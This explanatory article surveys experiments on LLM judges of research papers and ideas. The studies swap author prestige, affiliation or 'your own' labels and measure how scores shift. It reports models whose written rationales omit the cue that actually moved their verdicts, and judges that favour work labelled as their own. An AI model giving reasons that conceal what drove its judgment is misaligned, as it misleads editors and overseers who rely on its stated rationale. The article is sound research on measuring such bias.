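# Unacknowledged biases in language-model judgments of research ideas and papers

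## How language models judge papers and ideas, and what counts as an unacknowledged bias

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can review a scientific paper or pick the better of two research proposals. It usually gives reasons for its verdict. A model has an unacknowledged bias when some piece of information systematically affects its verdicts but it leaves that information out of its written reasons. Suppose a model rates a paper higher when a famous university is listed under the title, but its review discusses only the experiments. The whole review may be sensible, and an editor reading it could not tell that the university affected the rating.

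The use of language models as judges began with chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and other models evaluate chatbot answers in place of human raters. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. Pairwise comparison becomes impractical with many candidates because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, while absolute scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues also found that some judges favoured the first answer or the longer one, and they suspected but could not establish that some favoured their own answers. Those models are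 long obsolete, but model judges still explain their scores, which the paper claims as one of the method's two advantages. It is an advantage only if the explanation includes what actually influenced the score.

### Reviewing a paper

An LLM reviewer is a language model that reads a paper and returns scores, a written review or both. In a simple set-up, a program converts the PDF into text, adds the venue's reviewing guidelines and instructs the model to fill in the review form. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) used this set-up in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* with three models, including GPT-5, on 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference with a structured form and numerical scores. Each model filled in the form one field at a time, with its earlier answers included in the input to keep the review consistent. For the journal *Nature Communications*,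 whose referees write free-form reports without scores, the models wrote the whole review in one pass.

AAAI, a major conference on artificial intelligence, used such a system on live submissions in 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. For every paper, GPT-5 examined the story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the contribution), then the presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, in that order. It had a code interpreter for testing the mathematics and a web search for finding related work. It then drafted a review from its findings, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version.

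The organisers kept scores and recommendations out of the AI reviews, and each AI review accompanied at least two human reviews. The senior committee members and area chairs who decided which papers went forward could still read and consider the AI reviews. In a voluntary survey, 13.8% of the committee members who answered agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed.

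Few conferences officially use AI to review papers. Fichtl and colleagues examined the policies of 63 leading AI and language-processing conferences in May 2026 and found that only AAAI had an active AI review pipeline, while 13 prohibited reviewers from using AI at all. Private use by reviewers seems much more common. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers, which Fichtl and colleagues cite, 53% of reviewers reported using AI during peer review. Much of language models' influence on peer review is therefore probably undisclosed.

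### Ranking ideas

An idea ranker scores research ideas or picks the better of two, usually before anyone has done the research. Nobody can yet check its verdict against results, so a bad reason for the verdict is harder to catch than it would be with a finished paper.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that generates and ranks hypotheses. A scientist states a research goal, and several agents, each running the Gemini model with its own instructions, propose hypotheses, criticise them and enter them in a tournament. Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200 on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. In the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis with rating A has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) against a rival with rating B. Its rating then changes in proportion to the result (1 for a win,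 0 for a loss) minus the expected score, so beating a strong rival raises its rating more than beating a weak one.

Gemini also judges the matches. It compares lower-ranked hypotheses in a single comparison, and for the top ones it simulates a debate between scientists over several turns. The scientist then receives a ranked list with an overview and reads from the top, so a hypothesis that loses its matches for a bad reason may never reach a human reader. In the system's leukaemia study, for example, oncologists chose from the thirty top-ranked drug candidates.

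Researchers who test idea generation use similar judges, but the judges' rules differ in ways that matter for bias. The judge in *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-generated research ideas, compares two ideas on overall rating, soundness and contribution, and may call a tie on each. The evaluator in *DeepInnovator* (2026), a project on getting language models to produce original hypotheses, must name a winner on all five of its dimensions, even when it has no preference, so something irrelevant can decide the choice. As precautions, the prompt in *ResearchBench* (2025), a benchmark of scientific discovery, includes instructions to disbelieve performance claims in a hypothesis and to count extra detail neither for nor against it. Researchers would have to test whether a model follows these instructions.

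### Score, rationale and reasoning trace

The score is the verdict, either a number or a choice between two candidates. The rationale is the set of reasons the model writes for the reader alongside the verdict, such as the strengths and weaknesses in a review. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text the model produces while working towards an answer, and readers often never see it. The AAAI-26 reviews gave readers only a rationale. Co-Scientist adds a reasoning trace to its recommendations, and Gottweis and colleagues present this trace as a way to justify and audit the system's decisions.

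The set-ups also differ in what the model writes first.

| Set-up | What the model writes, in order | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 pilot (Biswas and colleagues) | Findings from five checks, draft review, self-critique, final review | None |
| ICLR form (Fichtl and colleagues) | One field after another, with the earlier fields in view | Numerical scores |
| Co-Scientist, single comparison (Gottweis and colleagues) | A short rationale, then the choice | 1 or 2 |
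| *LigBench* | Reasoning on each dimension, then the numbers | 1, 0.5 or 0 on each dimension |

The order of the score and the rationale matters because a language model computes each word from the text before it. A rationale written after the score cannot have affected it, but one written before the score can. The university's name can still affect the score in that case, both directly and by influencing which weaknesses the model lists, because it is in the input throughout. If the model produces a reasoning trace, it may also settle on a score there before it starts the review, so the rationale may come after the decision even when it appears before the score.

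A pipeline with several stages can also lose considerations before the final text. Biswas and colleagues planted errors in published papers and recorded which stages caught them. Of 154 planted errors that concerned a paper's significance, the stage devoted to significance caught 53%, and the final review identified only 45%. These were scientific errors, not biases, but a consideration missing from the final text may well have been present at an earlier stage.

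### Bias as a systematic shift

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) defines a bias as a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute. Calling a shift a bias in this sense does not imply that it is wrong, as it would in ordinary speech, because that depends on the task. For example, QwQ-32B selected candidates for interview 4 percentage points more often when their CVs showed better Spanish, which is reasonable for a job that involves Spanish-speaking customers but arbitrary for many others. The paper studies hiring, loan approval and university admissions, but the same definition applies to research.

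A cue is information that, on the face of it, should not affect a judgment of research, such as an affiliation, a label on the author, or whether an idea comes first or second in a pair. People disagree about whether some cues should matter, and most of all about whether an author's record is legitimate evidence.

Some serious faults fall outside this definition. Human reviewers gave the 50 ICLR submissions an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave them 6.8, and the other two models in that experiment gave 7.9. A reviewer that generous is not much use for deciding what to accept. But a model that adds the same amount to every paper is not responding to any cue, and its ranking of the papers would come out unharmed. (GPT-5's scores did correlate with the human ones, at 0.62. Those of the other two models hardly did.)

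To show that a cue causes a shift, researchers build counterfactual pairs, in which the two inputs differ only in the cue. In an invented example, a model has to fund or reject a proposal for predicting battery failure from charging data. One copy of the proposal names a famous university, and the other names a little-known college. If the model funds one copy and rejects the other, the pair is discordant. A single discordant pair is weak evidence that the cue caused the difference, because language models usually generate text with some randomness and can answer the same input differently on two runs.

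So the experimenter repeats the swap on 200 proposals. Suppose the model funds both copies of 90 and rejects both copies of 80. In the other 30 pairs, called discordant, it funds only the copy from the famous university 24 times and only the copy from the college 6 times. Noise alone would split these pairs about evenly. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, tests whether the split is too uneven to be noise. Here the statistic is (24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8, a value that noise would reach in roughly one experiment out of a thousand. The famous university's name gains a net 18 approvals in 200 proposals, a bias of 9 percentage points.

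This evidence applies to the set of pairs as a whole. Six flips went against the famous university, so perhaps about six of the 24 were noise too, and nobody can tell which ones.

### Influence and mention

Whether a cue moves the verdict and whether the rationale cites it are separate facts, which gives four possible cases:

- The cue influences the verdict and the rationale cites it. The review might point to the university's excellent facilities, and an editor who thinks this irrelevant can discount it.
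- The cue influences the verdict and the rationale does not cite it. This is the unacknowledged bias.
- The rationale cites the cue, but the verdict would have been the same without it. The review looks biased and the score is not.
- The cue neither moves the verdict nor appears among the reasons.

The Spanish result gives real examples of the two cases in which a factor influences the judgment. QwQ-32B favoured better Spanish without citing it as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues list the other six models they tested as also influenced by the quality of the Spanish, but report that those models cited it in their reasoning.

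Arcuschin and colleagues count an attribute as cited only when the text uses it as a justification. Under their rule, a review that merely repeats the authors' university in its opening summary has not cited it, but a review that dismisses the university as "not a factor" has. The second ruling is open to dispute, because if the score still moved with the university, the dismissal misleads the reader more than leaving the university out would have. The researchers apply the rule only to discordant pairs, since pairs with the same decision on both sides give no evidence of influence. They call a bias unverbalized when the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of those pairs, so an unacknowledged bias may still be cited in some of them. If the rationales in 4 of the 30 invented battery pairs cited the university, the rate would be 13% and the bias would qualify.

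Their loan experiment illustrates such a bias. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one of two applications and rejected the other, although they differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but said in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either response would seem competent if read alone. Across 2,500 applications, the model favoured members of minority religions by 3.7 percentage points, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

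Finding an unacknowledged bias requires measuring both the model's judgment and its written rationale, as tests of whether models state their reasons have shown on other tasks since 2023. The Co-Scientist team measured the judgment by running 2,000 matches with the two ideas in both orders. With a simple prompt, the older of two Gemini judges tended to favour whichever idea came second, and the debate prompt almost removed this tendency. The team compared only scores, so we don't know whether any rationale mentioned the order.

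In the AAAI-26 pilot, a second model read the finished reviews and flagged, among other things, judgments that gender or geography might have biased, and the organisers then inspected the flagged reviews. The second model did not have the papers, so it could catch openly prejudiced remarks but would pass a review whose criticisms all sounded reasonable, whatever had prompted them. Authors and committee members praised the AI reviews for their objectivity, one of the five most frequent compliments in the survey, but they were not much better able to detect bias, since they saw one review of one version of each paper. Double-blind reviewing kept most authors' names out of the input, although the same check found several papers that revealed their authors through acknowledgments or links. To find out whether the reviews depended on a cue, someone would have to run the same papers through the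 system again with the cue changed and, because the reviews carry no scores, compare something like the number and severity of the weaknesses.

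## Experiments that change only the author's name, rank or institution

Many journals use single-blind review, in which reviewers can see who wrote the paper, so the author line is an obvious cue to test. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 tested it on LLM reviewers with counterfactual pairs. Four report that prestigious authors or universities get better scores and the fifth reports no effect, although the measured effects differ less than these conclusions suggest. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and none is as recent as GPT-5, which reviewed papers for AAAI-26, so the effects may differ in size in current systems.

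### University rank

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) took 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, twelve from each of 21 sub-fields, half of them accepted and half rejected. Nine models read each paper in full, under the name of one invented author at one of sixteen institutions. Eight of the institutions rank near the top internationally, including MIT, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and Tsinghua. The eight lower-ranked ones are Savannah State University and Texas A&M University–Kingsville in the United States, Rostock in Germany, Henan in China, and one university each in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe. Every institution appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's, so each paper had 16 versions from higher-ranked institutions and 16 from lower-ranked ones. Pairing each of the first with each of the second gives 256 comparisons per paper. The researchers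 told the models to be "extremely selective and critical" and to give strengths, weaknesses and suggestions before an overall rating from 1 to 10.

All nine models rated the version with the strong university higher more often than the version with the weak one. The gap was widest for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small Google model. On the accepted papers, it rated the strong-university version higher in 25.2% of comparisons and the weak-university version higher in 7.4%, and the rest were ties. For Llama 3.1 70B, from Meta, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%. Averaged over the models, the preference appeared in every sub-field, although in neuroscience and cognitive science only three of the nine models showed it.

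These comparisons change more than a university's rank. The researchers chose names typical of each country, so moving a paper from Cambridge to Midlands State University also turns Oliver Brown into Tatenda Moyo and Britain into Zimbabwe. MIT and Savannah State make a cleaner pair, because both appeared with the same two American names. QwQ-32B rated the MIT version higher on 72 of the 252 papers and the Savannah State version higher on 22, so the effect does not depend on a change of country. (Savannah State is a historically Black university, so even this pair may not isolate rank.)

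As a baseline, switching the affiliation between two elite institutions, MIT and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, changed QwQ-32B's ratings on 78 papers, roughly a third of the total. The ratings favoured Max Planck on 44 of these and MIT on 34. The evidence for a prestige effect is that the split was more uneven, 72 to 22, when the institutions differed in prestige.

### Hard and soft ratings

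Macharla Vasu and colleagues report most of their results in two forms. Let p be the paper, m the details about the author, c the written comments and r the rating. The hard rating is the number the model outputs when it gives its most probable answer:

(r̂, ĉ) = argmax over r and c of P(r, c | p, m)

The soft rating keeps those comments fixed and averages over all ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gives it:

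soft rating = Σ r · P(r | ĉ, p, m), summed over r = 1 to 10

In an invented example, a paper lists a strong university, and a model assigns probabilities of 0.10 to a rating of 5, 0.70 to a 6 and 0.20 to a 7, for a soft rating of 6.10. When the same paper lists a weak university, the probabilities are 0.18, 0.70 and 0.12, and the soft rating is 5.94. The model outputs a 6 both times, so the hard ratings tie, but the strong university wins on soft ratings.

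The two measures can give very different results. For every 1,000 comparisons on accepted papers, the hard ratings of Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, favored the strong university 43 times and the weak one 15 times, and tied 942 times. Its soft ratings favored the strong university 686 times and the weak one 266 times, and tied only 48 times. The paper interprets this as hidden bias, meaning that post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model how to behave, has made the visible rating look neutral without removing the underlying preference.

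These results have another possible explanation. A hard rating, which is a whole number, stays the same unless the probabilities shift a good deal. A soft rating, which the researchers rounded to two decimal places, changes with almost any edit to the prompt, and a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by a full point. Leaving out ties, the strong university won 74% of the hard comparisons and 72% of the soft ones. The paper gives soft ratings for seven models, separately for accepted and rejected papers, and the hard ratings were more lopsided in 12 of these 14 cases. The soft ratings do show a slight preference for strong universities on many papers whose hard rating never changed. Testing whether post-training masks a larger preference would require comparing the same models before and after it.

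The paper also gives Ministral 8B a win rate of 87.9% for strong universities, which excludes the 94% of comparisons that were ties. The paper does not state the denominator, but the confidence interval and p-value are consistent with 51 wins in 58 decided comparisons. The pairwise figures above give 74%, so the significance test must have used a different set of comparisons. An editor who ran this model on two versions of a paper would get the same rating about nineteen times out of twenty. When the ratings differed, the version from the strong university would usually get the higher one.

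### Decisions to accept or reject

A small change in a rating matters most when it moves a paper across the acceptance line. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set this line for each of four models, using ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7% and the model's ratings of the papers with no author shown. They then added an affiliation to the papers and counted how many crossed the line. With QwQ-32B, 21.4% of the rejected papers crossed it when given a strong university and 17.5% when given a weak one, so the effect of prestige was much smaller than the first figure alone would suggest.

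The table converts the paper's percentages into counts, taking 126 accepted and 126 rejected papers.

| Model | Strong university: papers lifted / dropped | Weak university: papers lifted / dropped | Net advantage of strong over weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 27 / 4 | 22 / 10 | 11 papers |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 21 / 13 | 13 / 22 | 17 papers |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 8 / 22 | 4 / 30 | 12 papers |
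| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9 / 24 | 6 / 29 | 8 papers |

For QwQ-32B, showing an author from any university gained more acceptances than it lost. For the two DeepSeek models, it lost more than it gained, and even a strong university led to fewer acceptances than no author. Only Gemini rewarded strong universities and penalised weak ones relative to an anonymous paper. The last column shows the part that depends on prestige, which is 8 to 17 of the 252 papers (3% to 7%). The rest comes from showing an author at all, or perhaps from any change to the prompt. The experiment had no neutral author line to separate these two effects.

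Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Prestige over merit*, which adapts a method from labour economics, where researchers send employers identical CVs under different names. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, acted as editor and as reviewer for ten articles from *PNAS*, a multidisciplinary journal. The invented authors had one of 40 names and worked at Harvard, Stanford, or a much less prestigious public university in Massachusetts or California. The researchers ran each of five prompts 50 times for every combination of name, university and article, which produced 402,500 responses including the anonymous controls.

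As reviewer, the model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when a submission named an author, a large difference given the average rejection rate of 6.7%. A low-prestige university raised the rate by only 0.5 points compared with Harvard or Stanford, so on these estimates an author from a low-prestige university still did better on average than an anonymous one. The 0.5-point effect is barely significant (p = 0.045), and the paper describes most of its effects on rejection as fragile after correction for the number of tests. The disadvantage of a low-prestige university was 1.6 points larger for women than for men, and this effect did survive the correction.

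The large number of responses makes these estimates very precise, but only for the ten papers tested. All ten had already passed review at a leading journal, so few were borderline, and the results are weak evidence of how the model would treat an ordinary submission.

### Fame, seniority and publication record

Because a university is only weak evidence about an individual researcher, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also changed the author's own record, comparing someone with 100 publications at top venues with someone who had none. The models rated the well-published author higher in 6% to 52% of the comparisons, depending on the model and the group of papers, and lower in at most 11%. On accepted papers from weak universities, GPT-4o mini rated the well-published author higher 52.4% of the time and never preferred the unpublished one. Its preference between universities was much weaker, at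 15.3% against 6.2% on accepted papers. Comparing the two preferences is a little unfair, since 100 publications against none is about as extreme a contrast as possible.

The models also favoured senior authors. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated a senior principal investigator above an undergraduate in 40% to 48% of comparisons, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in fewer than 10%. Gender had no consistent effect. For example, QwQ-32B favoured women at MIT by 18.0% to 12.2% on accepted papers, while Gemini favoured men at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia by 19.0% to 13.3% on rejected ones.

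In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) put the names of real, famous economists on other people's work. They took 330 economics papers, three from each of 110 journals, and made 27 versions of each: ten with a leading economist's name, ten with a random name, six with a university and one anonymous. Four models rated the versions on a six-point scale, from definite rejection to acceptance without changes at one of the field's top five journals.

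GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher under the name of a leading male economist than when they were anonymous. This is more than the estimated difference between papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th and papers from the top 25. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 also rated papers higher under famous names. Random names made no detectable difference, and in an earlier version of the study the models rated papers higher under prominent economists' names than under those of lesser-known economists, which suggests that fame was the cause. All three models gave a smaller increase for leading women than for leading men. The experiment cannot distinguish gender bias from a difference in fame, because the five women may be less famous than the five men.

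The fourth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not follow the pattern for famous names, but it did respond to universities. According to the paper's results section, all four models rated papers from MIT and Harvard above anonymous ones, and Claude heavily marked down papers from Chulalongkorn University in Thailand. The abstract, however, lists only the other three models as favouring elite institutions.

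In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had four models score abstracts from five fields on ten criteria, from 1 to 5. The models then rescored the same abstracts with an impressive invented CV, an unimpressive invented CV, or the name of a famous researcher in the field. The CV tests used 500 abstracts and the test of famous names used 1,000. Unimpressive CVs lowered scores more consistently than famous names raised them, and impressive CVs had the smallest effect.

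Regression to the mean could explain some of the score changes, though. Many abstracts already had top marks and could not rise, so the researchers looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth and decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. Abstracts selected for an extreme first score tend to move back towards the average whenever something disturbs the score, so adding any text might raise the bottom group and lower the top one. The models ran without randomness and gave identical scores on a second run, which rules out ordinary noise but not this effect. A comparison using a neutral CV would have shown how much of the change came from the author's standing.

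### A reported null result

Alharbi (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, wrote 9,900 reviews of 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Alharbi either hid the author or gave the author an affiliation with a highly ranked institution or an invented minor one. Many of the reviews were of papers in which Alharbi had planted errors, and the comparison of scores uses only the other 5,940 or so.

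Qwen's mean score was 7.43 with the author hidden, 7.44 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with a minor one. Pixtral's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. Alharbi concludes that identity did not influence the scores. However, the statistical test behind that conclusion examined how often the models caught the planted errors, not the scores, and found no significant effect of prestige. Both models scored slightly higher with the prestigious affiliation than with the minor one, by 0.06 and 0.05 points, which is the usual direction.

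Alharbi's differences, 0.8% and 0.7% of the score, are also about as large as the gaps that other researchers call bias. Howell and colleagues found that a low-prestige university lowered GPT-4o mini's quality scores by 1.0% when it acted as editor and by 0.6% as reviewer. With 80,500 responses to each prompt, they could show that differences of this size were not due to chance.

The win rates in *Justice in Judgment* can be converted to roughly the same scale if we assume that every decided comparison differed by exactly one point. Gemini's split of 25.2% to 7.4% would then amount to an average gap of 0.18 points out of 10, compared with 0.09 for GPT-4o mini, 0.03 for Ministral 8B and less than 0.01 for Llama 3.1 70B. Alharbi's two models fall in the middle of this range. Effects of this size look much larger when reported as win rates among decided cases than as differences in mean scores.

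A prestige effect of 0.05 points matters more when the model's scores span a narrow range. Human reviewers gave the papers Alharbi used average scores from 3.4 for the clear rejections to 6.8 for the clear acceptances. When the models read the text without author information, their averages for the same groups all lay between 7.0 and 7.2. The prestige effect is trivial next to the human range but about a quarter of the models' range, mainly because these models are so poor at separating good papers from bad ones.

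The bonus for famous economists is above this narrow range. At 0.39 points, it is about a tenth of GPT-4o mini's average rating, which is about ten times the effect that Howell and colleagues, using a model of the same name, measured for universities.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Material | How the author appeared | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Nine | 252 machine-learning papers | Invented name with a real university, a career stage or a publication count | Strong universities won more often with all nine |
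| Howell and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Ten published papers from three broad fields | Invented name with one of four real US universities | 0.6% to 1.0% lower for low prestige |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Four | 330 economics papers | Famous name, random name or real university | 0.39 points out of 6 for leading men (GPT-4o mini) |
| Sajeva and Merialdo | Four | 1,500 abstracts from five fields | Invented CV or famous name | Lower with weak CVs, higher with famous names |
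| Alharbi | Two | 165 machine-learning papers | Prestigious affiliation or invented minor one | 0.05 to 0.06 points out of 10 |

The best-tested explanation for the differing results is the choice of model. *Justice in Judgment* gave nine models the same papers and the same prompt, and the share of ties between strong and weak universities ranged from 65% to 97%. A weak effect in Alharbi's two models is therefore compatible with a clear effect in Gemini.

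Explanations for the differences between models are mostly guesswork. Both Macharla Vasu and colleagues and Howell and colleagues suggest that post-training has reduced or reversed gender and racial biases. Howell and colleagues add that nobody seems to have trained models against bias toward prestigious institutions. Sajeva and Merialdo found the least bias in their smallest model and suggest that larger models know more about famous people and places. In the nine-model experiment, however, bias did not simply increase with model size. Ministral 8B, one of the smallest models, had the widest gap in soft ratings. The hard ratings of Llama 3.1 70B, the largest downloadable model, barely changed.

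The kind of cue also matters. GPT-4o mini responded more to a long publication record than to a strong university, and more to a famous economist than to a random name. Alharbi's minor institutions are invented, so a model can have learned nothing about them, whereas it may have read a good deal about Savannah State or the University of Lagos. Alharbi acknowledges that the experiment tested unfamiliarity combined with a modest name. None of the five studies compared an invented institution with a real low-ranked one.

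There is little evidence on whether these effects differ by field. As editor, GPT-4o mini penalised low prestige by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in biology and 1.7% in the social sciences, but each figure is based on three or four papers. Sajeva and Merialdo found broadly similar effects across their five fields. Fame may have an unusually large effect in economics, or GPT-4o mini may treat famous names this way in every field. Only a test of the same model on several fields could distinguish between these explanations.

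The prompts also differed. One was for an extremely critical conference review, another was for the judgment of a referee at a top-five journal, and Howell's reviewer prompts included abstracts of recent *PNAS* papers for context. No study tested whether rewording its prompt changed the effect of identity on scores. We also know little about the effect on borderline papers. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for these. *Justice in Judgment* offers weak support, since the gap was somewhat wider on rejected papers for six of the nine models.

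### Is an author's record legitimate evidence?

So far "bias" has meant only a systematic shift, and this shift may be reasonable. A reviewer cannot rerun the experiments or inspect the raw data, and a researcher with a long record of careful work is more likely to have done the experiments properly. Some evidence from human reviewing supports this. Laband and Piette (1994), as summarised by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, found that economics journals were more likely to accept papers by authors with ties to the editors, but that these papers were also cited more later.

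A standard formula from statistics makes the objection precise. Let s be the quality a reviewer perceives from reading the paper, and μ the average quality of papers by authors with a similar record. If both quality and the reviewer's errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the paper's quality is

w · s + (1 − w) · μ

where w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the reliability of the reading. Suppose that w is 0.9 and that papers from strong universities are on average one point better than papers from weak ones. Two identical papers then deserve estimates 0.1 points apart. Most of the university effects above are about this size, so their size alone does not show that the models are being unreasonable.

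Howell and colleagues reply that the two versions of a paper are otherwise identical, so the affiliation adds no information about the work. This is true within the experiment, because the researchers assigned the universities at random. But real affiliations are not random, and a reviewer who sees only one version cannot know that another exists. The swap shows that a model uses the affiliation, but not whether doing so makes its judgments more accurate. Testing that would require following real papers and checking whether those rated higher because of prestige held up better than the rest, which none of the five studies did.

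The objection also holds only if the model's expectations about different universities are roughly correct. Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, write 8,000 CVs for their invented authors. It gave tenure far more often to those at prestigious universities, although in the United States tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. This evidence is indirect because a different model did the reviewing, but it shows that a model's strong expectations about prestige can be wrong.

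There is a case for blind review even if an author's record helps predict a paper's quality. An editor can look up the record in a minute, but needs the reviewer for an independent reading of the paper. If the reviewer's score already reflects the author's reputation, an editor who also considers that reputation counts it twice. Reputation also depends partly on earlier reviews. If reviewers rely on an author's record of acceptances, one lucky acceptance early on can improve the author's chances for years. This is an example of what sociologists call the Matthew effect, in which recognition brings resources and attention, which bring more recognition.

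In a field experiment on human reviewers, Huber and colleagues (2022; also summarised by Pataranutaporn and colleagues) invited 3,300 potential reviewers to judge a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. Rejection was recommended by 22.6% of those who saw the laureate's name, 48.2% of those who saw no name and 65.4% of those who saw only the junior author's. In the formula, these reviewers put a lot of weight on the name and little on their own reading. None of the five studies changed the author in the same way for human reviewers and models on the same manuscripts, so it is unclear whether a model would add to the bias in human review or reduce it.

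Deleting the author line may not be enough to blind a model. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could tell who had really written six of the ten papers they used, because earlier versions or press coverage had entered its training data. They had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this. Alharbi removed the acknowledgements and reference lists as well, since authors tend to cite themselves. An unpublished research idea is harder to recognise, but it also gives the judge less to read. That makes w smaller, so the argument for considering the author's record is stronger for ideas than for finished papers.

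## Experiments that change only the statement of who or what did the work

Blind review hides the authors' names, but a submission may still state what did the work. ICLR requires every paper submitted for its 2027 conference to include a section on the authors' use of AI, and an LLM reviewer that receives the full paper reads this section. A system that prompts a model to improve or assess its own output also tells it where the work came from. Two studies used counterfactual pairs to test the effect of such statements. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, told ten models that a piece of work was their own or another model's. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, rewrote the AI-use section of 150 real submissions. Most of their models are much newer than those in the experiments on authors'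 names.

### A test of self-preference without writing style

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. It is hard to measure on ordinary text because when a model gives its own essay a high score, the essay may be better, or the model may favour phrasing that resembles its own.

Chae and colleagues removed the models' own phrasing by having them choose sentences instead of writing them. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the same pool of 200 one-sentence constraints for a story, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times without writing any stories. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier, which compared each selection with the five most similar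 ones, identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

The same ten models then judged all 300 selections without knowing who had made them. They gave scores from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, tellability (whether the story would be worth telling) and dimensionality (whether the elements depend on each other). Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average than the others'. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers fitted this regression:

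score = constant + a · own + judge + selector + selection

Here "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 if another model did. The judge term accounts for some judges being stricter than others, the selector term for some models making selections that all judges rate highly, and the selection term for the same selection being scored more than once. The coefficient a is how much higher a judge scores its own selections after these adjustments.

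With all ten judges, a was 0.18. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between selections, and at least 81% of their ratings in every dimension fell on two adjacent scores. Without these two, a fell to 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). It makes sense to exclude them because a judge that scores everything alike will seem to favour itself whenever the others rate its selections poorly.

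The result applies to the average judge, though. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let *a* differ between them, the average was still 0.18, but its interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44. The judges varied widely, so some may favour their own selections while others mark them down.

### The effect of the label alone

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the models whose work they were judging. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge's blind scores for the two had to be within 0.25 points on average and within one point on every dimension. The judge then rated each selection separately, three times described as "your own selection" and three times as the work of "another language model", so each description was false half the time. This two-by-two design gave the following average scores.

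| | Label says "your own" | Label says "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge made the selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model made it | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The regression for this experiment has one coefficient for the label, one for the true source and one for their interaction, which shows whether the label has a different effect on the judge's own selections. All three can be calculated from the table. Changing the label on another model's selection raises the score from 4.48 to 4.91, so the label effect is 0.43 points. Changing the true source while keeping the "another language model" label raises the score by only 0.02. On the judge's own selections, changing the label raises the score by 0.42, so the interaction is −0.01. Only the label effect is statistically significant.

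The researchers matched the pairs on each judge's own blind scores, which would have removed most of any self-preference before the labels appeared. The tiny effect of the true source therefore shows that the matching worked, not that the judges are impartial. Evidence on impartiality has to come from the blind experiment.

Averaged over the ten judges, the label "your own" raised scores by about 0.15 points compared with blind scoring, and "another language model" lowered them by about 0.28. Roughly two thirds of the gap between the two labels therefore came from marking down work attributed to other models. Six judges showed both effects. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the scores of work labelled as their own and barely changed those of work labelled as another model's, while GPT-5.5 only marked down work labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under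 both labels.

Chae and colleagues discuss two earlier explanations for self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) attribute it to familiarity, meaning that models favour text they find predictable. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. Familiarity cannot explain the label effect, because the sentences are identical under both labels. Recognition fits better if a label saying who or what wrote the text can have the same effect as recognising the writing, but Chae and colleagues offer this only as speculation.

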